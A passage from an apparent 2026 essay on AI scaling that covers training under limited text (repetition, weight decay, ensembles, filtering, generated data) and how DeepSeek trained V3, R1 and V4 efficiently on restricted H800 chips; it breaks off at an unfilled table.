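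The essay *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) argues that the main aim of architecture research is to push back the bottlenecks to further scaling, and that lowering loss at a fixed size is secondary. Attention, for example, compares pairs of internal vectors, and in large models the resulting scores can grow too large for the chip's number format. QK norm rescales the vectors before they are compared, which has little effect on loss in small models but is vital for stable training of large ones. Mixture of experts is a clearer example. According to the essay, the largest dense models have hundreds of billions of parameters, while the largest sparse (mixture-of-experts) models have around 10 trillion.

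The same holds for the software and training settings around a model. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) counts good optimisers, careful schedules and reliable infrastructure among the conditions needed for scaling to work. Gundlach and colleagues agree that their measure misses some of this. Normalisation and learning-rate schedules gave modest gains in their tests, but also make training more stable and more likely to converge.

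This kind of research loses much of its value if compute stops growing, because its purpose is to allow the next increase. It keeps some value because memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its stored data, also limits models at the present scale. Methods that use less bandwidth make existing models cheaper to run and able to handle longer texts. The essay ranks memory bandwidth as the most expensive resource on Nvidia-type chips, followed by computation and then memory. On some other chips the order is reversed, so a laboratory that has to change its hardware has new bottlenecks to work on even if its total compute stays flat.

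### What a compute-poor researcher could have found

A researcher with one good chip could have found most of the small improvements. Rotary encoding, better normalisation and better activation functions all improve models that train within hours. The researcher could also have found better data, which at that scale improved models more than all the changes in model design combined. However, the 44-fold gain is an upper limit on what such a researcher would have found alone, because the recipes and datasets that Patel and Han tested include choices that better-funded groups had already made.

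Limited compute would also have been enough to develop the Transformer and to discover that its lead grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured the two different scaling slopes on only eight old chips. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, however, they estimate that all of the decade's algorithmic progress may total only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to ten years of Moore's law.

Researchers working only at small scale could easily have missed other discoveries. The corrected split between model size and data brings little at small budgets. A small experiment on mixture of experts could have shown little benefit, or a shrinking one, depending on how much text it used. QK norm would have looked unnecessary. Some results reverse with scale, as those on filtering training data may. In such cases, a researcher working at one small size would have recommended the wrong choice for larger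 budgets.

Much of this risk comes from testing at a single size. A researcher with a small fixed budget can learn more by splitting it over several model sizes, tuning each one separately and comparing the slopes of the scaling curves, than by using it all on one larger run. This would have revealed the Transformer's growing lead, and probably that of mixture of experts, but not instabilities that start only in much larger models. It also could not have shown whether a gain at 10²² FLOP would be 50-fold or 500-fold.

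## Experiments on training with limited data

Patel and Han gained more from better training text than from better model design, but good text is in limited supply. If developers keep the number of tokens per parameter fixed, compute grows with the square of the amount of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by about 3 percent. At those rates, developers need twice as much text every year. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the recent pace of chip sales, they would still need 1.6 times as much.

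### How much usable text exists

In Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The estimate, which researchers still use in 2026, excludes text too poor to train on and allows for several passes over the rest. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this stock would support a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their 80 percent interval for the year in which developers use it all is 2026 to 2032.

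The date depends heavily on how many tokens developers use per parameter. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites an estimate that the largest pretraining runs today use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run needs about 40 trillion tokens. But many developers train small models on far more text per parameter. At 600 tokens per parameter, a ratio the paper takes from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, the same compute would need about 220 trillion tokens, most of the estimated stock.

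In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, but that date was too early. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimated stock of usable text about fivefold. They also found that models can train on the same text several times, which raised the estimate another two- to fivefold. Both findings came from research on using data efficiently, so the size of the stock depends partly on the methods available.

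The web's growth also overstates the supply of new human writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. That share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years.

Training text is especially scarce for languages other than English, good code, mathematics and medicine, according to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025). Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of web content and that Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites experiments on bilingual models in which good text in a second language partly substituted for text in the scarce language.

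### What a repeated token is worth

The simplest way to get more out of a fixed amount of text is to train on it more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure how quickly text becomes less useful as it is repeated (*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, 2023).

Their formula starts from the assumption that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the pass before it. If a dataset has U unique tokens and the model repeats it R times after the first pass, the effective amount of data is

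D′ = U + (1−δ)U + (1−δ)²U + … + (1−δ)^R U

The repeats form a geometric series, which adds up to U × (1−δ)/δ × (1 − (1−δ)^R). Let R* stand for (1−δ)/δ. When δ is small, (1−δ)^R is close to e^(−R/R*), so

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

When R is much smaller than R*, D′ is close to U(1 + R), so repeated text is nearly as useful as new text. As R grows, D′ approaches but never exceeds U(1 + R*). The researchers fitted the formula to 182 of their runs and found R* = 15.39, so each repeat is worth about 6 percent less than the one before.

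| Total passes | Repeats (R) | Effective text, in multiples of U | Average worth of a token compared with fresh text | Worth of the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.97 | 98% | 97% |
| 4 | 3 | 3.7 | 93% | 85% |
| 8 | 7 | 6.6 | 83% | 66% |
| 16 | 15 | 10.6 | 66% | 39% |
| 64 | 63 | 16.1 | 25% | 2% |

Training a model four times on the same text is nearly as good as training it once on four times as much text. In one test, an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained four times on 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5 percent higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens.

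Muennighoff and colleagues also estimated that parameters lose value beyond the number that suits the unique text, with a fitted constant of 5.31. Since this is smaller than the 15.39 they fitted for repeated data, they advised developers who are short of text to use most of their extra compute for more passes instead of a larger model. Python code could also replace up to half of the text without lowering scores on ordinary language tasks. They expected that doubling the data with code and then training on it four times would be as good as having eight times as much text.

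### Corrections to the formula

In this formula, extra passes over the data can become useless but never harmful. Real models overfit, which means they memorise their training text and get worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues removed many of the runs where this happened before fitting the formula.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a term for the harm. The simplest version of their formula is

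L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1+R))^β + P·R·N/U

The formula counts repeated tokens in full as data and applies a separate penalty that grows with the number of repeats and the number of parameters per unique token. P measures how easily a training method overfits. The researchers trained hundreds of models, with up to 1 billion parameters, and found that a more detailed version of the formula fitted them almost perfectly. They then trained the models that three different rules recommended for the same budget of 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

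| Rule | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The best model was the largest one with the fewest passes over the data, the opposite of the 2023 advice. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the basic loss formula. The 2023 team had taken its constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, but those constants explained only 71 percent of the variation in the team's own single-pass runs. Constants fitted to the team's own data explained 99 percent, and with those the two analyses agree.

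Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided relying on a fitted law. For each run with repeated text, they looked up how much fresh text would have given a model of the same size the same loss in a single pass. Tokens in a second pass were worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of fresh ones. They then calculated the number of passes at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones:

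R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter, counting repeats. The limit is about 5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about 10 at 300. The 2023 formula puts this limit at about 25 passes, so its figure of 66 percent for 16 passes is probably too optimistic for most models. The finding about two passes holds up well, but the one about four is less secure. When eight models of different sizes were trained on the same billion tokens for four passes, repeated tokens were worth 0.81 as much as fresh ones in a small model and 0.59 as much in a model 17 times larger.

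The timing of the repeats also matters. Models trained several times in a row on each chunk of text did worse than models trained with the same repeats spread over the whole run.

The studies differ most on how much compute is useful when training on a fixed amount of text. Chai and Xiong's formula predicts that the best model for 500 million tokens has 164 million parameters and trains for 5.3 passes over the data, and that any further compute raises the loss. That takes about 40 times the compute of a single pass with a model of the usual size for that much text. In Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments with 100 million tokens, reaching the lowest loss took about 7,000 times the compute of the corresponding single pass. Different training settings may explain part of the gap, because some settings make overfitting much less severe.

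### Training as if compute were free

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get from a fixed 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. With ordinary settings, adding more passes over the data or more parameters eventually made the loss worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

The first remedy was weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step and so makes memorising harder. The best weight decay for the largest models was more than 30 times the usual value. When weight decay, learning rate and number of passes through the text were retuned for each model size, the loss kept falling as models grew, even at 140 times the usual number of parameters for that much text.

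Ensembles improved the result further. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text. Each model starts from different random values and picks up somewhat different patterns. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the projected limit for a single model of unlimited size. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched what the standard recipe would have achieved with 3.75 times more text. The projected figure for an unlimited number of models of unlimited size was 5.17 times, but this depends on several successive extrapolations.

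Even at eight passes per model, training the five models would take about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while a single pass by a model of the usual size would take about 10¹⁶. The ensemble therefore reduced the text needed by a factor of almost four but increased the compute by a factor of several thousand.

Running an ensemble also takes a lot of compute, since every model in it has to process each request. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a single model, the same size as each of the eight, on a mixture of that text and the original text. The new model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement. A developer can therefore use most of the extra compute only once, during training.

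The approach also worked on a small model that had already finished pretraining. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, one of Meta's open models, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models averaged 40.6 percent on three sets of mathematics problems, compared with 39.2 percent for one model trained normally on the full 73 billion tokens. Weight decay didn't help here, so the gain came from smaller training batches, repetition and ensembling.

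### Contests that fix the text and free the compute

BabyLM, an annual challenge, limits entrants' training data to roughly the amount of language a child hears. Its standard tracks allow 100 million or 10 million words, and *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track covering English, Dutch and Chinese. Entrants can train on the text up to ten times, but the rules don't limit FLOP, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026).

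The 2025 winner for language tasks on the 10-million-word track was a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides. Ordinary language models only predict the next word. Each pass over the data can hide different words, so one sentence yields many training examples. The winning entry also changed which words it hid as training went on. Other strong entries combined masking with next-word prediction or used diffusion, a related method that starts from heavily masked text and restores it in steps.

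Work outside the contest points the same way. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) finds that diffusion does better than next-word prediction on repeated text. Its analysis uses the 2023 formula, which cannot represent overfitting, so its comparison of actual runs is stronger evidence.

BabyLM set no compute limit, but in the first challenge the 10-million-word track drew more entries than the other two tracks combined. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives the track's low compute requirements as one reason. The results are therefore better evidence of what clever training can achieve on small compute budgets than of what very large budgets could achieve.

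In qlabs' newer contest, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), entrants try to get the lowest loss from 100 million tokens. Separate tracks allow 15 minutes, one hour or two hours on a machine with eight H100 chips, and another has almost no compute limit. qlabs notes that the approaches vary a great deal with the budget. Within weeks, an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens. The ensemble used a tenth of the text but had 3,600 times as many parameters as the 20-token rule would suggest. In an online discussion of the contest, the organisers said they had borrowed ensembling and heavy regularisation (methods such as strong weight decay that discourage memorising) from Kim and colleagues.

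### Filtering helps small runs and can hurt large ones

Developers usually discard most of the text they collect. The widely used DCLM-Baseline dataset keeps about 1 percent of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which leaves 3.8 trillion tokens. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 20 trillion. Mohri and colleagues tested whether such strict filtering still makes sense when compute is plentiful but text is scarce.

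Researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept half of the sample and the strictest kept 2.1 percent. They trained models of many sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version for many passes, then measured the loss on other text, including educational text. With small compute budgets, training on the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. With enough training, models of at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to do better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on most of the filtered versions.

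Large models also tolerated low-quality data. The researchers shuffled the words in web documents and added up to eight times as much of this text as the original sample contained. Small models got worse, but a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with most of these mixtures than with the original sample alone. A model can still learn from a shuffled document that "France" and "Paris" are related. Adding random strings of letters, which contain nothing useful, did little harm to large models.

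Their explanation is that a large enough model can handle good and bad text in separate parts of its network, while a small one has to use the same parts for both. They proved a version of this for a very simple linear model. The explanation does not cover text that looks good but is false. A model trained on text that often gives Copenhagen as the capital of France will learn that. In a small check of documents related to exam questions, documents that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one.

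The more text a model trains on, the more compute it needs before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text, and this threshold rises steeply. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over 670 million tokens to reach it, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Extending the trend to their full collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues projected a threshold near 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute of the largest training runs today. Developers would reach it in five or six years if training compute grew fourfold a year, and in about eight if it grew 2.5-fold. The projection covers a 24,000-fold increase in the amount of text, so the date is much less certain than the direction of the trend.

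Filtering remains worthwhile for a developer that lacks the compute to train on all its data. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports clear gains on eight tasks when Google's Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens instead of the same number chosen at random. The two results are consistent because a filter replaces poor text with better text when the number of training tokens is fixed, but only removes text when the whole collection is small enough to train on repeatedly.

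Filtering would keep its value if compute stopped growing below the crossover point. If compute kept growing while text did not, the human-designed filter would eventually perform worse than a method that simply uses more computation, as Sutton's argument implies. Forethought suggests that the gains from other improvements may also shrink at large scale, even if they seem constant.

### Generated text

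Developers can also use models to write training text. It seems this can't work, because a model's output contains no information that was missing from its training data. Studies of model collapse have found that models trained on the output of earlier models can get steadily worse.

Generated text can still help a model learn more from existing data. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model, used it to generate text, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of real and generated text. The second model was clearly better than the first. One theory is that it combines patterns the first model learned with others it learns on its own, much as an ensemble would. The mixture had to include real text to avoid collapse.

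Another approach uses models to rewrite real documents. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes generators trained to produce faithful and informative versions of their sources, and concludes that generated text has to stay grounded in the source. A rewritten page adds no new facts, but it states the existing ones in different words, so a model can train on them without memorising one wording.

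Generated data can add new information to a model's training data when something outside the model checks it. A program can test whether generated code runs or whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, and developers can keep only what passes. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues found that generated data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding.

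Generating the text also takes compute. Writing one token takes about 2N operations for a generator with N parameters, and training a model of the same size on that token takes about 6N. One generator therefore adds about a third to the compute needed to train on the text. An ensemble of eight generators raises the total from 6N to 22N operations per token, nearly four times as much.

Unlabelled machine-written text on the web is a different problem, because nobody has checked it or tied it to a source. Mohri and colleagues used pages collected before 2023, so their results on unfiltered text may not hold for today's web.

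### Saving text by spending compute

Most ways of saving text use more compute, so a shortage of text and a shortage of chips often call for opposite choices.

| Choice | When compute is scarce | When text is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Passes over the text | One | Several |
| Model size | Set by the compute budget | Larger than the text would normally justify |
| Weight decay | Standard | Much stronger |
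| Filtering | Strict | Loose, or none at very large budgets |
| Number of models trained | One | Several, then distilled into one |

Whether a method helps can depend on which resource is scarce. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 gave a worse model at every compute budget when each token appeared only once, but it also cut the overfitting penalty P by about 70 percent. With 250 million unique tokens and several passes, the higher weight decay overtook the standard 0.1 at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, its perplexity was 20.3, compared with 23.1 for the standard setting.

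Extra compute can keep improving models for some time after text runs out. In the Hoffmann formula, with both exponents at 0.35, the best split of a budget leaves equal amounts of loss from limited model size and from limited data. Making the model enormous while the text stays fixed removes the half that comes from model size. Matching that with a balanced run would take about 7 times more text and 7 times more parameters, and so roughly 50 times more compute. Villalobos and colleagues put the possible gain at up to two orders of magnitude, followed by a plateau. That is a gain in model quality, and achieving it would take far more compute because the last part requires extremely large models.

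The formula ignores overfitting, so the gain may be smaller unless better methods limit it. That makes research on overfitting more valuable when text is scarce. Villalobos and colleagues noted that leading laboratories spend far more on compute than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck.

A cap on training runs would make most of this research less useful. At the proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would need about 2 trillion tokens, which DCLM-Baseline provides. At 600 tokens per parameter, a model would still need only about 10 trillion. Developers under such a cap would have far more ordinary English text than they could use, and would gain most by choosing their training text carefully. A laboratory working in a language with little text online could still run short.

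## How DeepSeek trained large models on restricted chips

DeepSeek, a Chinese company set up by the hedge fund High-Flyer, had plenty of text to train on but few chips. At the end of 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o on many tests. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, while companies such as Google and Meta had clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. DeepSeek has published detailed papers on its methods, so outsiders can judge which ones make up for restricted hardware and which would be useful to any laboratory.

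### What the H800 lost

Nvidia designed the H800, a modified H100, to comply with US export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists two reductions. Links between chips in the same server carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900, and 64-bit arithmetic is slower. Scientific simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, but AI training uses 16 bits or fewer for most of its work, so the second reduction barely affected DeepSeek. The slower links mattered because a large model must be split across several chips.

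Each DeepSeek server contains eight chips. NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection, joins the chips within a server, and a slower network called InfiniBand joins the servers. An H800 can transfer about 160 gigabytes a second in each direction over NVLink in practice, and about 40 over InfiniBand.

The slower links most clearly affected how DeepSeek divided the model. A common method, tensor parallelism, splits each large multiplication between several chips, which then exchange partial results in every layer. DeepSeek avoided it during training because the H800's NVLink was too slow. Instead, it divided the layers into 16 successive stages and spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers.

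DeepSeek was also short of chips. Its network design could connect up to 16,384, but Zhao and colleagues report that the company installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". Any method that saves arithmetic or memory helps with that shortage, however fast the links between chips are.

DeepSeek was already cutting hardware costs before it used the H800. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes its earlier cluster of 10,000 A100 chips, an older Nvidia model. DeepSeek used a cheaper version of the chip and wrote its own communication software, which roughly halved the construction cost. The cluster reached 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's own A100 system.

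### Storing less for each token

Each attention head stores two lists of numbers about each earlier token, a key and a value. The key helps determine whether the token is relevant to later ones, and the value holds the information it passes on. These keys and values form the key-value cache. In long conversations, rereading this cache takes more time than the arithmetic.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one short list of numbers and stores only that list. To recover each head's key and value, the model multiplies the list by learned matrices. The model learns the compression during training, along with its other parameters.

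According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 128 heads, and each key or value has 128 numbers, so ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. Latent attention instead stores a compressed list of 512 numbers and another 64 that encode the token's position, or 576 in all. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, that comes to 70,272 bytes per token.

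| Model | Numbers stored per token in each layer | Cache per token | Cache for a text of 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 if it used ordinary attention | 32,768 | 4,000 KB | 512 GB |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 2,048 | 516 KB | 66 GB |
| V3 with latent attention | 576 | 70 KB | 9 GB |

Llama's cache is also far smaller than ordinary attention would need, because groups of heads share keys and values. Latent attention shrinks the cache further but requires extra multiplications to recover the keys and values.

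### Many small experts

A component called the router picks the experts for each token. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) split each expert into smaller ones so that the router could pick from more combinations. Choosing 2 experts from 16 allows 120 combinations. If each expert is split into four, choosing 8 from 64 needs the same amount of computation and allows 4.4 billion. The design also includes shared experts that process every token, so the others can specialise.

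In most layers of V3, each token goes through eight of 256 experts and one shared expert, so it uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues put training at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. The compute that trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens would have trained Llama on about 1.5 trillion.

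Spreading the experts over many chips saves time only if the experts receive similar amounts of work. If too many tokens go to one expert, the other chips have to wait for the chip that holds it. The usual fix is to add a penalty to the training loss when the work is uneven, but a strong penalty makes the model perform worse.

DeepSeek gave each expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when choosing experts. After each training step, the bias drops by 0.001 if the expert was overloaded and rises by 0.001 if it was underloaded. The bias affects which experts the router picks but not how heavily their outputs are weighted.

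In models with 229 billion parameters, this method raised the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 70.7 to 74.5 but lowered the MMLU score from 68.3 to 67.2. A smaller test suggests that the gain doesn't depend on the bias itself. The usual penalty, which balances the work within each text, gave a loss of 2.258. The bias, which balances the work over a whole batch of texts, gave a loss of 2.253, and a penalty applied to the whole batch gave the same result.

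### Arithmetic in eight bits

Chips multiply numbers faster when the numbers have fewer bits. Moving from the usual 16-bit format to 8 bits doubles the theoretical speed and halves the memory needed, but the format DeepSeek chose rounds each number by up to about 6 percent.

Outliers make the rounding worse. Software normally scales a whole table of numbers so that the largest just fits the format, and one extreme value can then push the rest towards zero. DeepSeek used a separate scale for each group of 128 values inside the network and for each 128-by-128 block of parameters.

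The H800 also loses precision when it adds up 8-bit products, because it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. In one test with 4,096 products per sum, the error reached nearly 2 percent. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the partial sum to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products.

DeepSeek also kept higher precision in the parts of the model where errors would do the most damage, including attention, the router, the steps that normalise values, and the first and last layers, which turn tokens into numbers and back. It kept the main copy of the parameters in 32 bits because each training step changes them by amounts too small to record in 8 bits.

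DeepSeek tested the method on models of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it in V3. After roughly a trillion tokens of training, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with 16-bit training.

Zhao and colleagues describe a logarithmic 8-bit format for sending data between chips that gave better accuracy than the standard ones. DeepSeek did not use it because converting numbers to and from it could add 50 to 100 percent to the transfer time.

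### Hiding communication behind computation

In every layer, each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to return. For V3, these transfers take about as long as the computation, so training could have taken up to twice as long if the chips had been idle during the transfers.

DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe to keep its chips busy. DualPipe pairs a forward pass, which makes predictions, on one batch with a backward pass on another, so a chip can compute for one batch while it exchanges data for the other. It also feeds batches into both ends of the 16 stages at once, which shortens the idle time at the start and end of each training step. DualPipe needs a second copy of the parameters in memory, but each chip holds few enough parameters that the extra memory use is manageable.

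Traffic between servers also depends on which experts the router picks. If a token's eight experts sit in eight different servers, its data crosses the slow InfiniBand network eight times. DeepSeek limited each token to experts in at most four servers. The data crosses InfiniBand once per server, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips inside. This at least halves the worst-case InfiniBand traffic.

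The limit on servers addressed the gap in speed between links within a server and links between servers. That gap is even wider in H100 clusters, because the H100's links within a server are more than twice as fast as the H800's, so the method would have been useful without the export rules.

Handling the traffic also takes processing power. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the H800's 132 processing units for it, which left about 15 percent of the chip unavailable for arithmetic. The company wrote part of the software in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips, and asked chip makers to build separate hardware for the job.

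The network between servers has eight separate planes, one for each chip in a server. This allows two layers of switches to connect 16,384 chips, compared with 2,048 in an ordinary two-layer network. Zhao and colleagues' cost estimates work out to about $4,400 per chip, compared with $7,500 for a three-layer network. At the size DeepSeek built, an ordinary two-layer network would have cost about the same per chip, so the design saves money mainly in larger clusters. It also keeps congestion in one plane from spreading to the others.

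Better software could not fully make up for slower links. Zhao and colleagues calculate that moving data over InfiniBand limits V3 to 67 tokens a second for each user, with one expert per chip and 32 tokens in each batch. The same calculation gives about 1,200 for Nvidia's newer GB200 system, which links 72 chips at 900 gigabytes a second.

### Predicting two tokens at a time

V3 has an extra module that predicts the token after the next one. The module's errors count towards the training loss, so the model learns from two predictions at each position in the text instead of one. When the finished model generates text, the module predicts a token ahead, and the main model checks that prediction while producing its own next token. The predictions are right 80 to 90 percent of the time, which makes generation about 1.8 times as fast.

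The training benefit is less certain. DeepSeek compared 229-billion-parameter models trained with and without the module. The model with the module scored 53.7 on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 44.5 without it, but its MMLU score was slightly lower. The loss on general text barely changed, so by the usual measure the compute-equivalent gain was close to 1.

### Which methods the restriction caused

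If laboratories with plenty of compute also use a method, it is a general efficiency gain, even if scarcity led DeepSeek to it. Leading American companies keep most of their designs secret, so any comparison with DeepSeek's methods has to rely on open models and earlier research.

| Method | What it saves | Evidence from outside DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Latent attention | Memory when running the model | Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 shrink the same cache by sharing data between heads |
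| Many small experts | Arithmetic | Google built mixtures of experts earlier, and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models are also mixtures of experts |
| 8-bit training | Arithmetic, memory and traffic | Nvidia's chips supported it before V3, and the Blackwell generation handles finely grouped scales directly |
| Overlapping communication and computation | Waiting time | DualPipe extends published scheduling methods |
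| At most four servers per token | Traffic between servers | DeepSeek dropped the limit in V4 |
| Multi-token prediction | Time to generate text | Researchers at Meta had proposed it |
| Eight-plane network | Switches | It is a form of a layout that Nvidia's software already supported |

DeepSeek directly attributes only one choice, avoiding tensor parallelism, to the H800's slower links. Those links also explain some of its work on scheduling and low-level code, though large mixture-of-experts models need to overlap communication with computation on any chip. Latent attention relieves a memory shortage that the H800 did not cause, and the rounding problem in 8-bit sums affects the H800's whole generation of chips.

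The chip shortage may still have led DeepSeek to adopt these methods earlier and combine them more thoroughly. Zhao and colleagues know of no open large model trained with 8-bit precision before V3, even though the hardware already allowed it. This fits the idea that scarcity can bring a one-time gain.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek reported how many chip-hours V3 took and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

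| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The total of about 2.79 million chip-hours works out to 1,361 hours, or 57 days, on each of 2,048 chips. That total is plausible, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict 2.5 million hours for a model of this kind. It concluded that V3 follows the known scaling laws. Its dollar estimate is about half of DeepSeek's because it assumes cheaper compute.

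The figure covers one successful training run. DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, the cost of running the model for users, and the training of other models that V3 relied on. One of these was an internal version of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, which wrote some of V3's post-training examples. The figure also uses an assumed price, so it isn't what DeepSeek spent on its own cluster.

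The published tests show that the excluded experiments used a meaningful amount of compute. DeepSeek compared 8-bit with 16-bit training, two ways of balancing load across experts, and training with and without multi-token prediction, each on models of about 230 billion parameters. If every comparison took two runs, the runs processed about 4.2 trillion tokens. At 155 billion operations per token, that is about 18 percent of the compute used to pretrain V3.

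DeepSeek's full research budget is unknown. The ratios of research to training compute that Whitfill and his co-authors assumed for other laboratories would give a total of $7 million to $56 million at the same rental price.

DeepSeek limited the compute it used for experiments by testing each method thoroughly on small models, tuning it briefly on large ones, and then combining all the methods in a single full training run. This approach works only if results from small tests hold at large scale. For these methods they mostly did, although the largest tests were already too big for a laboratory with little compute.

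### R1 and sparse attention

R1, released in January 2025, has the same architecture as V3. It writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so it generates far more text per question than V3. Its main training method, reinforcement learning, also requires generating many attempts at each problem. Fast generation and a small cache therefore became more valuable after R1.

DeepSeek's version of reinforcement learning also saves compute. Many methods train a second model, usually as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer will probably score. DeepSeek's method doesn't need the second model because it generates a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

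Long texts were also a problem, because with ordinary attention the computation needed to write each token grows with the length of the text. V3.2-Exp, an experimental model from September 2025, introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention. A small indexer gives every earlier token a rough score, and full attention is then computed over only the highest-scoring ones. DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half when it released the model.

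### V4: texts of a million tokens

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 in two sizes, Pro and Flash. The company's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two new kinds of attention that alternate between layers. One merges every four tokens into one cache entry and reads only the entries that an indexer selects. The other merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all of them. Both also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, which preserves detail in nearby text.

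When a text is a million tokens long, an ordinary layer would read a million entries for each new token. In V4-Pro, a layer of the first kind selects 1,024 of 250,000 entries, and a layer of the second kind reads about 7,800. Compared with V3.2 at this length, V4-Pro uses 27 percent of the operations per token and 10 percent of the cache, although it uses more parameters for each token. V4-Flash uses 10 percent of the operations and 7 percent of the cache.

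V4 also dropped the rule that each token may use experts in at most four servers. DeepSeek redesigned how it divides work between chips so that training stayed efficient without the rule.

Training became less stable as DeepSeek's models grew. V3 trained without serious interruptions, but V4's loss sometimes jumped, and DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers. It limited those values, a technique it credits to OpenAI. It also had the router choose experts using a slightly older copy of the parameters, which slowed training by about 20 percent, so DeepSeek did this only for a while after each jump.

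If training compute is estimated as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of training tokens, the compute DeepSeek uses to train a single model has grown little.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
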